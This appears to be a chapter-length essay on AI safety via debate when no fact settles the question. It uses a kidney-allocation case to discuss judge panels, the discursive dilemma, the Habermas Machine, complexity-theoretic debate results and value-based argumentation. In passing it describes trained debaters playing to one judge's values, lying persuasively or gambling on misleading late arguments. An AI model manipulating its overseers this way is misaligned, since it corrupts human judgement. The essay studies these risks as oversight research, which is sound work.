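A fourth view of debate holds that one judge's verdict cannot guide a decision that affects people with different values, however good the arguments were. A traveller judging a debate about their own holiday is the only person who has to live with the verdict, but a verdict about the kidney affects two patients and the people who care about them, who may not share the judge's values. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* mostly limits its discussion to one person's values because that problem is already hard, but it adds that the group case still matters.

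The main argument for this view is that the choice of judge often decides the outcome. Suppose, after the debate, two members of the ethics committee would favour the younger patient and one would favour the older. If a single member judges, the result depends on who is on duty that night. Debaters trained on that member's verdicts would also learn to appeal to that member's values and could ignore everyone else's. With a panel of three, a debater has to convince at least two members.

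Courts often let one judge decide for people who disagree. But the losing side has reasons to accept the ruling that do not depend on the judge's values. For example, an elected legislature passed the law, and the losing side can appeal. A hospital that relied on one person's verdict about fairness would need a similar justification. If it used a panel instead, it would have to decide how to combine the members' verdicts.

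### Reflecting before or after the vote

Irving raised this problem in his interview with the Future of Life Institute as a question of order. Each person could first reflect, with the help of as many debates as they need, and everyone could vote once their views have settled. Alternatively, everyone could follow the same debate and vote on who won.

Irving saw dangers in both long solitary reflection and voting on each debate. Long reflection could be disastrous if it starts with the wrong person. A vote offers some protection, since the others can outvote one person who reaches a terrible conclusion, but it offers little if the argument that misled that person also misleads most of the others. Voting on each debate avoids the long solitary reflection, but people whose own views are consistent can still, as a group, vote for statements that contradict each other. Irving expected the solution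 to be a hybrid of the two. He did not know what it would look like, but thought it would involve policy as well as technical research.

Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested a brief period of reflection before group discussion in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*. They assigned 1,173 Americans to groups of three to discuss a disputed policy, such as whether the police should use live facial recognition in public. For seven minutes beforehand, some participants talked to an AI system that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

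The AI conversations improved the discussions. About 62% of the AI conversation groups scored above the median video group on a measure of how well people justified their views and responded to others, although a language model did the scoring. The benefit appeared only in groups whose members disagreed at the start. Writing alone did not improve the discussions, and it left people with slightly more extreme views than the video did.

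Reflecting with the AI also affected when people changed their rating of the policy. Before the discussion, 30.1% of those who had talked to the AI changed their rating, compared with 23.0% of those who wrote alone and 17.4% of those who watched the video. By the end, the average change was about the same in all three conditions. Seven minutes of reflection may therefore affect how people argue more than what they conclude. Irving was worried about much longer reflection, which Li and colleagues did not study. But their results do suggest that people who reflect first should have something to question them, as an opponent in a debate is supposed to do.

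### Three consistent judges and an inconsistent panel

The contradiction Irving warned about can arise with only three judges. Suppose the case for the older patient, who has waited longest, depends on two premises:

- **P:** Between patients of equal need, waiting time decides.
- **Q:** These two patients have equal need.

The judges all agree that the older patient should receive the kidney if and only if both premises are true. Judge 1 accepts both. Judge 2 accepts P but thinks the younger patient needs the kidney more, because that patient has 25 years of life to gain. Judge 3 thinks the patients' needs are equal but rejects P, since some people join the list late only because their doctors were slow to refer them.

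| | P: waiting decides | Q: equal need | The older patient gets the kidney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call this the discursive dilemma.

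One of the main reasons for trusting a short debate is that strong debaters would expose any false step. The dilemma undermines this reason for a panel, although it still holds for each judge alone. The debater for the younger patient could defeat the argument in front of Judge 2 by attacking Q, or in front of Judge 3 by attacking P. In front of the whole panel, that debater loses two to one on either premise, even though the panel would favour the younger patient two to one in a direct vote. Each debater would therefore try to control which question the panel votes on.

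The hospital could decide in advance what the panel votes on, but each option has a drawback. If the panel votes on the premises and the hospital draws the conclusion, the older patient receives the kidney, though only one judge supports that outcome. If the panel votes on the patients, the younger one receives it, and the hospital has trouble explaining why. It cannot tell the older patient that waiting doesn't matter or that the other patient's need is greater, because a majority rejected each of those claims.

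A better voting rule would not remove the problem either. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that, for connected propositions like these, no rule can guarantee a complete and consistent set of group verdicts if it accepts any consistent views the judges might hold, counts the judges equally and treats every proposition in the same way. Every rule therefore fails at least one of these requirements. Voting only on the premises, for example, treats the conclusion differently from the premises.

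Debate can sometimes resolve the dilemma before the judges vote. If Judge 2 rejected Q because they mistakenly believed dialysis was failing the younger patient, a debater could point to the medical records. Judge 2 would then accept both premises, and the panel would favour the older patient consistently. But if Judge 2 rejected Q because they think having more years to gain is a form of need, the records would not change their mind.

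### When a majority is more likely to be right

Condorcet's jury theorem, which came up earlier for a group of 101 judges, gives a reason to prefer even a small panel to a single judge. Suppose three judges vote independently and each is right with probability *p*. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are, so the probability is

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

If three judges are each right 60% of the time, independently of one another, the majority is right 0.216 + 0.432 = 64.8% of the time, which is better than any one judge.

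This works well for a question such as whether the older patient's dialysis is failing. The theorem applies to the question of who should receive the kidney only if there is a correct answer that is the same for all the judges. Moral realists can say there is one. If there is none, a two-to-one vote shows which view is more common on the panel but gives no evidence that that view is true.

A defender of debate could define each judge's correct answer as the one that judge would give after long reflection. But the judges may then have different correct answers. Suppose two of the three would eventually favour the older patient and the third the younger, and each votes in line with their own eventual view 60% of the time. The probability that the panel votes for the older patient, as the majority would after reflection, is 55.2%. This is lower than the 60% for each judge alone because the third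 judge votes for the younger patient 60% of the time.

Another reason to take a majority vote, besides accuracy, is that it gives every judge an equal say. This may be a fair way to settle a disagreement even when nobody is mistaken. People who defend a panel on this ground should claim that the result was fair, not that the panel discovered the right patient through debate.

### Looking for agreement instead of a winner

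Debate rewards a system for defeating the other side. Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system with nearly the opposite aim, which they named the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher known for his work on public argument. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe how it helps a small group, usually of five people, write a statement they can all endorse:

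1. Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each person would rank them, and the system uses these predictions to hold a simulated election.
3. The participants rank the leading statements themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
4. The system drafts new statements that take the criticisms into account, and the participants rank those.
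5. They choose between the original winner and the revised one.

People in this procedure alternate between reflecting and voting, so it is an example of the hybrid Irving had in mind, though on a much smaller scale.

Tessler and colleagues tested the system on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, most of whom they recruited through an online platform. In one experiment, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were other participants who had received some training and could earn a bonus, so the result does not show that the system outperforms professionals. In the three largest tests, people chose the statement revised after criticism over the original between 64% and 68% of the time.

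Agreement within the groups, measured as the share of members on one side minus the share on the other, also rose by about eight percentage points. In a group of five, one person changing sides can move this measure by 40 points, so the average effect equals roughly one such change in every five discussions. Agreement did not rise when people only read and rated one another's opinions.

People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions received a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. This is some evidence against the worry that a system that looks for agreement will ignore minorities. However, participants' own views moved towards the majority more often than away from it, with the majority growing in about 30% of discussions and the minority in 20% to 26%.

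The researchers repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Before the discussions, 60% agreed that the country should try to reduce the number of people in prison, and afterwards 75% did. Views on Brexit did not change. People may have changed their minds about prisons because they heard good reasons, but the experiment cannot confirm this, since nobody knows the correct answer. The system also does not check facts, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions could lead to an ill-informed statement. A debater would have much more reason to expose a mistake that everyone in the group shared than a system that seeks endorsement does.

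### What agreement can hide

Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), objects that the Habermas Machine treats agreement as the goal of deliberation. He argues that Habermas required only that people be open to agreement, since otherwise they are just trying to impose their views, and that a good discussion can still end without it. He says the machine's design does not let people conclude that their positions are irreconcilable. Participants also write and vote in private, so they never have to defend their opinions to one another. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a similar objection from Volpe, who argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with the free discussion that deliberation requires.

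Tessler and colleagues anticipated part of this. They say that a group statement can describe several opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a disagreement they still have. A follow-up by Tessler and others, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), defines common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they believe it. On this account, a good statement can prepare people for a vote by clarifying what they disagree about.

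This reply answers the objection that the machine must hide disagreement, but it also limits what the machine can decide. All three kidney judges might agree that waiting time and years of life both matter and that reasonable people weigh them differently. That would be accurate, but the hospital could not use it to decide which patient to call.

Palomo Hernández is also right that the method of adding up people's preferences involves a choice of values. He goes too far in saying that the machine takes those preferences as given and only adds them up, because many participants changed their views during the process. The follow-up describes an earlier version of the system, for which the researchers tried several methods. One gave everyone's preferences equal weight, and another considered only the person who disagreed most. Suppose four committee members rate a draft policy 7 out of 7 and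 the fifth rates it 1, while a second draft gets 5 from each of the four and 4 from the fifth. The first draft has the higher average, 5.8 against 4.8, but the second is better for the person who likes it least. The committee has to decide whether to go by the average or the lowest rating before any system can choose a draft.

Larger groups make the system's work harder to check, because nobody can easily tell whether a statement fairly reflects a thousand opinions. The follow-up also warns that a system seeking endorsement from so many people may produce short, bland statements. It mentions debate as one possible remedy. One AI system could claim that the statement leaves out a common objection, and another could dispute this. Debate seems well suited to this task because what people wrote is a question of fact, and the judge can read the opinions in question.

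### AI systems that stand in for people

Researchers who use AI models to predict human verdicts during training could use one model for each panel member, but the models' predictions may agree more than the people's verdicts would. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) studied a public website where AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users. Opinions that the agents wrote from memory, without asking their users about the topic, resembled one another more than opinions based on an interview. Their average similarity was 0.745, compared with 0.649 for the interview-based opinions, on a common measure of text similarity. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same words. The comparison is rough because only 33 opinions came from interviews. However, agents with longer records of their users' views did not write more distinctive opinions.

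*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Groups of language models that started with people's recorded beliefs reached agreement more often than the human groups had. Using such models in place of the public could therefore understate minority views, according to the study. Its main evidence comes from a reasoning task, and the tendency might be weaker or reversed on questions of value. If a panel of AI judges seemed to agree about the kidney, their agreement might reflect habits that the models share. Judges with shared habits would not be independent either, so the jury theorem would give little reason to trust their majority.

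### Reporting the spread of answers

Researchers could report how a panel's members divided and why, instead of forcing them to agree. Deliberative polling already does something similar with people. Organisers survey a representative sample of the public, give everyone balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the subject in small groups, and then survey them again. The group does not have to reach a decision, and the result is the distribution of opinions after people have had time to learn and argue.

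Pluralistic alignment applies the same idea to AI systems. Its supporters want a system to reflect the range of values people hold instead of a single set. When someone asks about the kidney, the system could explain the main reasonable answers, report how many people hold each, or answer from a viewpoint the user chooses. A debate could provide the material for all three responses if a panel with different values judged it and the researchers kept every vote.

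This would also deal with the discursive dilemma, at least in theory. "Most judges accept P, most accept Q and most reject the conclusion" accurately describes three people, even though it would be incoherent as the position of a panel. The hospital also learns more from this description than from the verdict alone, because it shows that the two judges who favour the younger patient have different reasons.

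Disagreement about values may also be permanent. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who thought that some values conflict in ways no argument can resolve. On this view, democracy should let people keep disagreeing, so that the losing side can challenge a decision later. The essay objects that an AI system must optimise for something, such as consensus or satisfied preferences. Reporting the minority's reasons makes a later challenge easier, whereas declaring a winner of the debate may make the question look closed.

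Training debaters is harder without a single verdict. If each debater is rewarded for its share of the panel's votes, it still gains by persuading people, but it may neglect judges it cannot win over. Researchers could instead reward debaters for predicting how the panel will divide. They could check those predictions, but the debaters would then be learning about people's opinions, and they would get the full reward for accurately predicting how a prejudiced panel votes.

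The strongest objection is that some decisions need a single answer, such as which of two patients should receive a kidney. A report that two judges favour the younger patient and one favours the older leaves the hospital to choose a rule, and the obvious rules give different results. Majority voting would give the kidney to the younger patient. A lottery weighted by the votes would give the older patient a one in three chance, which respects the minority but may seem arbitrary to a judge who thinks one patient has the better claim. The panel would not need such a rule if one patient had the stronger case under every judge's ranking of values.

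Low and colleagues found a milder form of this problem when they compared ten ways of producing a group statement. No method was best at both representing the agents' views and giving a policymaker something to act on. The result is tentative because the ratings came from two language models and covered only ten discussions. But it fits the kidney case, where the statement everyone could endorse did not name a patient.

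The spread of opinion may be most useful earlier, when people are writing the rules. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* describes how the American system for allocating kidneys in the early 2000s considered time on the waiting list and expected years of life. Critics questioned its fairness to older people and to different demographic groups, and whether it recognised urgent cases. After public consultations with patients, doctors and others, a new algorithm weighed ten variables, and both doctors and patient groups praised the change. The process took 20 years. The algorithm can rank patients as soon as a kidney becomes available, but only because someone eventually fixed the weights, and people who had argued for different weights had to accept the same ranking.

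## Whether a debate can settle when no fact ends it

The American kidney algorithm always ranks one patient above another because it applies the same weights every time. A debate can be just as decisive if its judge responds to arguments in a fixed way, even when the debaters have no facts left to check. But the hospital may learn only what this particular judge would decide.

### The PSPACE theorem

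The theorem about idealised judges covers PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Irving and colleagues state that for any such problem, one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play in a debate with polynomially many steps solves the problem.

A "problem" here means a set of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the first player can force a win from each position in a board game with a limited number of moves. "Polynomial" means growing no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. Under optimal play, a debater who can force a win always does.

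The proof is short. A standard result in complexity theory lets anyone rewrite a question q from a PSPACE problem as a formula of this form:

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

H is the judge, a polynomial-time program that outputs 1 or 0. Alice, who argues for "yes", chooses the statements marked ∃, and Bob chooses the ones marked ∀. Alice can force a win exactly when the formula is true, that is, when the answer to q is yes.

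In the theorem, we choose a judge to fit the problem. For the board game, the judge, H, only has to check that the players followed the rules and see who won. In the hospital, we can't choose the judge to fit the problem because the ethics committee already has its members. We can still ask which patient would win in front of a given member if both debaters argued perfectly. This question has an answer as long as the debate has a limited number of turns and possible statements, and we can find it by working backwards from the last statement.

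Suppose Alice argues for the younger patient. She can open in two ways, and Bob can reply in two ways. The table shows how one hypothetical judge would rule on each pair of arguments.

| Alice's opening | Bob replies that the older patient has waited six years longer | Bob replies that choosing by age is unfair |
|---|---|---|
| The younger patient would gain 13 more years | Alice wins | Alice wins |
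| The younger patient has lived 30 fewer years | Alice wins | Bob wins |

Alice should open with the 13 years, because she then wins whatever Bob replies. If the judge found the waiting time more convincing than the 13 years, Bob would have a winning reply to each opening, and the older patient would get the kidney. Neither calculation uses any information about who ought to receive the kidney.

The proof therefore needs a fixed judging function, H, but not a moral fact. Even a judge who always favoured the patient whose name came first alphabetically would give the game a definite winner. Irving and colleagues describe the judges in their model as "limited but free of error". In the board game, an error would be a miscounted score, but in the kidney case, nobody could call a verdict an error without first saying what it should have been.

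### Human judgement as a black box

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) represents a task as a set of written instructions, M, and an oracle, O, which answers yes or no whenever the instructions call for human judgement. The oracle is a black box because a person's judgement, unlike a program's code, cannot be inspected, so the proofs do not depend on how people reach their answers. The paper's motivating example is a language model that drafts a law or a contract, where every passage has to be correct and "correctness is defined by human judgement".

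Another example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice has to find the relevant studies, leave out any with clear methodological flaws, and combine the rest statistically. Whether a flaw is clear is a matter of judgement. Suppose Alice leaves out a study and estimates that three-quarters of people would agree that it has a clear flaw. If Bob disputes this, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to three-quarters. Nobody has to check the rest of the review, because Bob would have disputed an earlier step if it had been wrong.

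Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that if very extensive human reflection could verify a solution, two competing debaters and a small number of human judgements could verify it too. That number would stay the same however long the task was, if people always gave the same answer to the same question. This result is close to what supporters of debate as an aid to reflection hope for, but it assumes that the debaters can write out their reasoning in steps that a careful person could check.

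For the kidney, the instructions might be to look up how many years each patient would gain and how long each has waited, then ask a person which difference matters more. The first two answers are in the records, and the last one decides the case. Debate can spare people thousands of small judgements, but this case requires only one, and a person still has to make it. Longer instructions might be to collect the committee's verdicts on a thousand similar cases, find the principle that fits most of them and apply it. Debaters could check that a system had followed these instructions. But other instructions might favour the other patient, even if people's answers to each question stayed the same, and the committee would have to choose which instructions to use.

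Brown-Cohen and colleagues also allow for people who answer inconsistently, by giving each answer a probability. They require that the task not be too sensitive to these probabilities: if none of them changes by more than ε, the probability of the final answer must change by less than K times ε. The honest debater then wins at least three times in five, and repeating the debate can raise that rate. The number of human judgements needed for a disputed step does not grow with the length of the task, but it does grow with K², and in the published protocol it is nearly 20 million when K is 1.

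They leave open what happens if the oracle answers some questions incorrectly. But if human judgement defines what is correct, a human judgement can only be incorrect by some other standard. For a methodological flaw, that standard could be what experts would say after a careful reading. For the kidney, it could be the judge's own view after long reflection, if there is such a view.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a standard of this kind exists. It treats people's true preferences as a function f that gives the desired action for each state of the world. In this model, f is hard for people to compute, for example because it requires long-term planning, but easy for an AI system. The debaters have to learn f from the judge's verdicts. A judge counts as valid if, for every question, the debater who speaks first can defend exactly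 one answer against every reply. Each valid judge then determines exactly one f, although different judges may determine the same one.

Assuming that f exists is reasonable when someone knows what they want but not how to get it. For example, a city that wants to minimize road injuries may need help predicting which speed limit would do that. The assumption is less reasonable in the kidney case, where the difficulty is deciding what to want.

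Other formal work on AI oversight has not removed this difficulty. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols that use one AI system instead of two debaters, but its tasks still rely on an oracle. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) instead have a person check claims such as "this conference schedule has no conflicts". Their model excludes statements without a definite truth value, so it would exclude the kidney question if that question has no true answer.

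### Two judges and the last word

Suppose each debater in the kidney case gives only its best argument, and the judge scores both and chooses the patient whose argument scores higher. Judge 1 gives the 13 extra years of life a score of 5 and the six extra years of waiting a score of 4. Judge 2 gives them 3 and 5. The table also shows what happens if Judge 1 multiplies the score of the last argument by 1.5.

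| | Years of life | Waiting time | Patient chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 5 | 4 | Younger |
| Judge 2 | 3 | 5 | Older |
| Judge 1, with extra weight for waiting time, heard last | 5 | 6 | Older |
| Judge 1, with extra weight for years of life, heard last | 7.5 | 4 | Younger |

Without the extra weight, neither judge's choice depends on who spoke last, so both debates settle, but on different patients. This can happen even when both judges are clear-headed and well informed. A panel could vote, but no change to the order or length of the debate would remove the disagreement.

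With the extra weight, Judge 1 always picks the last speaker as the winner. The verdict is still a function of the transcript, so the debate has a definite winner once someone has fixed the speaking order. But Judge 1 is no longer valid under the definition by Lechner and colleagues, because there is no answer that the first debater can always defend. Whichever patient the first debater defends, the opponent can win by replying with the other argument.

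The same habit would not change Judge 2's verdict, because even with the extra weight, the years of life would score only 4.5 against 5 for waiting time. The last word reverses a verdict only when its weight is greater than the ratio of the higher score to the lower, which is 1.25 for Judge 1 and about 1.67 for Judge 2. A mild habit can therefore change the verdict in a close case but not in a clear one. This is a problem for debate, because people probably want help most with close cases.

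The order of turns can affect the verdict on factual questions too. In the 2018 digit experiment, with six pixels, the honest debater won 90.4% of the time when it moved last and 87.4% when it moved first. Researchers could use the digit labels to identify the wrong verdicts. In the kidney case, a researcher could see that the order changed the verdict but had no label to check which verdict was wrong.

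Irving and colleagues suggest several remedies. The debaters could make their statements at the same time, or they could hold two debates, each speaking last once, and the judge could decide who did better overall. With Judge 1, the younger patient would have 5 + 7.5 = 12.5 points and the older patient 6 + 4 = 10, so the younger patient would win, as they would without the extra weight. A third remedy is a handicap, like the 6.5 points the second player receives in Go. Taking two points from the last speaker would give scores of 5 to 4 or 5.5 to 4, and the younger patient would win both times. But a handicap requires judges to give scores, and Irving and colleagues say it is unclear how to ask for them.

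These remedies work because Judge 1 has a steady view that the habit distorts in a regular way. They would not help in the same way if the scores themselves depended on the judge's mood. In the repeated-choice studies about kidney patients, people changed their answers about the same pair of patients without hearing any new argument. Holding the debate in both orders would still treat the patients equally, but there might be no steady view to recover.

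Unreliable verdicts can also cause many mistakes in training. Lechner and colleagues consider problems on which the debaters would make at most d mistakes with a reliable judge. They show that for some of these problems, if k verdicts are wrong, the number of mistakes is at least proportional to k times d, even if the debaters cooperate. In learning from labelled examples, a good method makes about k mistakes when k labels are wrong and k is large. The debate result covers the worst case, so a judge who wavers occasionally may do less damage in practice.

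### Why an argument can fail against one judge and succeed against another

Scores show that two judges disagree but not why. Trevor Bench-Capon, a computer scientist at the University of Liverpool, developed a formal explanation based on the values that arguments promote. His paper *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* starts from an earlier model, which consists of a set of arguments and a list of which arguments attack which. In that model, a person can defend a set of arguments if none of them attacks another and the set counters every attack from outside. In the kidney case, the argument from years of life and the argument from waiting time attack each other, so a person can defend either one, and the model gives no reason to prefer either.

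Bench-Capon adds to the model the value that each argument promotes and an audience, which is a ranking of those values. If argument A attacks argument B, A defeats B for an audience unless that audience ranks B's value above A's.

In *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, Bench-Capon gives the example of a dispute about income tax. One person wants to raise it to promote equality, and the other opposes this because they think society should reward enterprise. Bench-Capon points out that the two may agree about the tax's effects and that equality and enterprise are both good. Neither has made a mistake that the other could expose. They disagree about which value matters more, and each can reasonably keep their own argument after hearing the other's.

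An audience that ranks years of life above waiting time will accept the argument for the younger patient, and an audience with the opposite ranking will accept the argument for the older one. *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation* (Kim, Ordyniak and Szeider, 2011) gives the general rule. If every argument promotes a different value, each argument is acceptable to an audience that ranks its value highest, but it is acceptable to all audiences only if no other argument attacks it. The two kidney arguments attack each other, so neither is acceptable to every audience.

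Now suppose a laboratory test shows that the organ does not match the younger patient. Bench-Capon treats a factual argument as free of values and lets it defeat any argument it attacks, however the audience ranks the values. The test result therefore defeats the case for the younger patient for both audiences. Nothing is left to defeat the case for the older patient, so both audiences accept it. Judges 1 and 2 would agree, although neither has changed their values.

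### Agreement without a shared ranking

Bench-Capon's main result is that an argument can sometimes win under every ranking even without a decisive fact. His example is a case from the philosophy of law. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own, so he enters the house of Carla, another diabetic, and uses some of hers. The table gives a simplified version of the dispute.

| Argument | Value | Attacks |
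|---|---|---|
| Necessity: Hal was justified, because people may do anything to save their own lives | Life | Limit |
| Danger: Hal put Carla's life at risk, because she may need the insulin | Life | Necessity |
| Replacement: Hal must replace what he took | Property | Danger |
| Poverty: Hal cannot afford to, and nobody should die because they are poor | Life | Replacement |
| Limit: nobody may save their own life by endangering someone else's | Life | Poverty |

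For someone who ranks property above life, the poverty argument promotes the lower value, so it cannot defeat the replacement argument. For someone who ranks life above property, the replacement argument cannot defeat the danger argument. The danger argument then defeats the necessity argument, so nothing defeats the limit argument, which defeats the poverty argument. The replacement argument survives under both rankings, so both people should conclude that Hal must replace the insulin, without having to agree on whether life or property matters more.

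A debater can attack an opponent's argument by appealing to the same value that argument relies on. The attack will succeed unless the opponent can answer it, whereas an appeal to a different value may fail if the judge ranks that value lower. Suppose a second kidney, which suits only the younger patient, is certain to arrive next week. The debater for the older patient can then argue that giving them the first kidney would save 37 years of life between the two patients, instead of 25. A judge who cares only about years of life should accept this, and so should one who cares only about waiting time. The argument depends on a fact about the second kidney, but it changes the verdict by appealing to years of life, the value that had favoured the younger patient.

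Even when every audience accepts a conclusion, their agreement depends on the arguments raised so far and can disappear when those change. Bench-Capon considers a version where Carla is a pharmacist who does not need insulin. The danger argument no longer applies, so whether Hal must replace the insulin depends on the ranking again. If someone then argues that another diabetic may rely on Carla's supply, the replacement argument can again succeed under both rankings.

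Debate seems well suited to finding out whether an argument survives every ranking. Ten values have 3,628,800 possible rankings, far too many for a person to check, and no known method is fast in every case. But if Alice claims that her argument survives all of them, Bob needs to name only one ranking under which it fails. The judge can check that ranking by following the attacks, without deciding whether it is the right one. In the kidney case, each debater could defeat the other's claim immediately. The judge could then report that the choice depends on how one ranks the two values, which is a kind of abstention with a reason anyone can check. The debaters would still have to agree on which arguments exist, which values each argument promotes and which attacks make sense.

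The model also doesn't account for how much of each value is at stake, so an audience that ranked years of life above waiting time would choose the younger patient even for one extra day of life. A ranking that applied only to the case at hand could avoid this. Bench-Capon, Doutre and Dunne (2007), in *Audiences in argumentation frameworks*, think people do rank values this way. They agree with the philosopher John Searle that people usually arrive at their rankings by reasoning about what to do, rather than having them in advance.

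If so, a committee member may begin the debate without having ranked years of life against waiting time, and form a ranking while listening. This can be compatible with the PSPACE theorem, because H takes the whole transcript as its input. A judge may change their mind during the debate as long as the same transcript would always lead to the same verdict. But Alice or Bob would then win partly by shaping the judge's ranking, and another transcript on the same question might produce a different one.

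### When the judge's view stops moving

Irving and colleagues proposed a test of whether a debate settles. By the final statement, further argument should no longer convince the judge. If each new statement still swings the judge to the other side, debate is not working. Researchers can measure this by asking for the judge's opinion after different statements.

Suppose a judge reports a number after each statement, positive when they favour the younger patient and negative when they favour the older. The reports 6, −5, 6, −5, 6, −5 show no sign of settling, so the verdict depends on when the debate stops. The reports 7, −1, 3, 1, 2, 1.5 seem to be settling, because each change is half the size of the previous one. If that continued, all later statements together could move the judge by at most 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 0.5 points, and the judge would still favour the younger patient. But the pattern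 might not continue, because news that the organ did not match the younger patient could reverse the verdict at any point.

Judges usually declare only a win or a loss, which may make late swings more common. A Go player who is behind may start a large, risky fight, because losing by many points is no worse than losing by a few. A debater who is behind may similarly try a surprising or misleading argument near the end. Irving and colleagues suggest that the judge could instead award scores between −1 and 1, so that a gamble likely to make things worse would lower the debater's expected score.

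Failing the convergence test is a good reason to distrust a verdict, but passing it is a much weaker reason to trust one. A judge's verdict may stop changing because they have heard every important argument, or because they are tired or had made up their mind before the debate began. Without the extra weight, Judges 1 and 2 would both pass the test but choose different patients.

A whole training process can also settle on a wrong answer. Lechner and colleagues construct a problem in which the debaters face the same question every round and the judge responds consistently. One time in four, the first debater begins with a wrong answer and a flawed argument that the right reply would expose. The opponent never gives that reply, so the wrong answer keeps winning and the first debater never changes it. The usual measure counts only how many rounds the opponent would lose in the worst case. By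 that measure this opponent plays optimally, because in the worst case it would lose every round whatever it did. When the researchers instead penalised the opponent for losing rounds it could have won, the expected number of mistakes fell to at most 1.5. They could identify the failure because their problem had a correct answer. If the same thing happened in debates about the kidney, researchers would see a stable winner but have no correct answer to check it against.

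### Does reflection have one end point or several?

Even an ideal debate could end in different conclusions if longer reflection would too. Everyone might reach the same conclusion after enough reflection, as some moral realists would expect. Or each person might reach the same conclusion however they reflected, but that conclusion might differ from person to person. A single person could also reach any of several conclusions, depending on which arguments they met first.

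Bench-Capon and colleagues quote Searle's argument that even among perfectly rational people with perfect information, "rational disagreement will still occur", because their values and interests may differ and still be rationally acceptable. On this view, Judges 1 and 2 might reflect for a hundred years and still choose different patients. Someone who expects agreement can reply that people with perfect information would also understand why others hold different values, and that this might change their own. Searle's claim does not rule out this possibility, and nobody can test it.

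One person could also have several end points because their beliefs conflict, and the order in which they hear the arguments may affect which belief they give up. A committee member might believe that every year of life counts equally, whoever lives it, and also that nobody should lose their place in a queue because they are old. The kidney case puts these beliefs in conflict. If the member first hears about the 13 years the younger patient would gain, they may give up the belief about queues and treat waiting time only as a tie-breaker. If they first hear about someone passed over at 60 after seven years of waiting, they may decide that years of life do not all count equally. Either choice could leave them with consistent beliefs and make the arguments for the other set of beliefs seem weaker.

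A person who considered every argument in every order might eventually overcome the effect of hearing one of them first. That is a reason to define the end point by unlimited reflection, but a real debate follows only one path. Researchers could look for signs of several end points by holding debates on the same question with different openings. Each debate would need a different but similar judge, because a judge who had heard an earlier debate would remember it. If the debates settled on different patients, the opening would probably be affecting the result, but the researchers could not tell whether the judges would have agreed with more time.

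The number of end points matters for the formal models too, because the function f that Lechner and colleagues assume gives only one desired action for each situation. If a person could end up favouring either patient, a defender of debate could choose one way of reflecting as the standard, but would have to justify that choice. The function could instead give three possible answers: "younger" if the person favours the younger patient at every end point, "older" if they favour the older patient at every end point, and "neither" otherwise.

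A debater could then win by showing that the result depends on the path of reflection, much as Bob can win by naming a ranking under which Alice's argument fails. This would be harder to show, because the judge can inspect a ranking but not the end point of reflection. The kidney question might have no single answer, but other questions about the same kidney probably would. For example, however the committee member reflected, they would almost certainly want one of the patients to have it rather than have it wasted.

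## How a debate about values could be tested without a known answer

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* explains that people want debate for questions that have no other source of truth, because if they had one, they could train AI systems on it directly. Without one, an experimenter cannot measure whether a debate reached the correct answer. Tests of debate on value questions therefore usually have to rely on partial agreement. For example, if debates led judges to waste the kidney, almost everyone would count that as a failure, whichever patient should have received it. The paper recommends starting with simple questions whose answers the experimenters can verify, and expects the work to get harder as the questions become more value-laden.

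### What a good test needs

Irving and Askell list nine properties they would like a test to have. They treat the last two as desirable but not essential.

1. The experimenters know the true answer.
2. A false answer is plausible.
3. The debaters know more than the judge.
4. A full proof of the answer would not fit within the length limit.
5. The judge can check some facts.
6. Nothing except the arguments, such as a nervous voice, gives the liar away.
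7. There are enough questions, judges and debaters for reliable statistics.
8. The question involves a known bias, such as racial prejudice.
9. The task resembles real uses of AI, including questions of science and ethics.

Ethical questions with both a known answer and a plausible alternative are hard to find. A judge can tell without a debate that a surgeon may not skip a patient because he dislikes her accent, and no debater could make the opposite view plausible. The kidney case has two plausible answers, but nobody knows which is right. Irving and Askell expect the same problem with tests of ethical bias, because reliable answers are scarce on subjects where people disagree.

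It is unclear what it would mean for debaters to know more than the judge about ethics. They could easily know more about a medical topic such as dialysis, but then the test might only measure how well debate conveys medical facts. The test also needs debaters who can lie well, and they may be easier to find in ethics. Irving and Askell worry that most experts have practised only telling the truth, but name law, politics and philosophy as possible exceptions. They suggest running many different experiments, each covering part of the problem, but warn that this could miss how the parts interact.

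### Two résumés and one name

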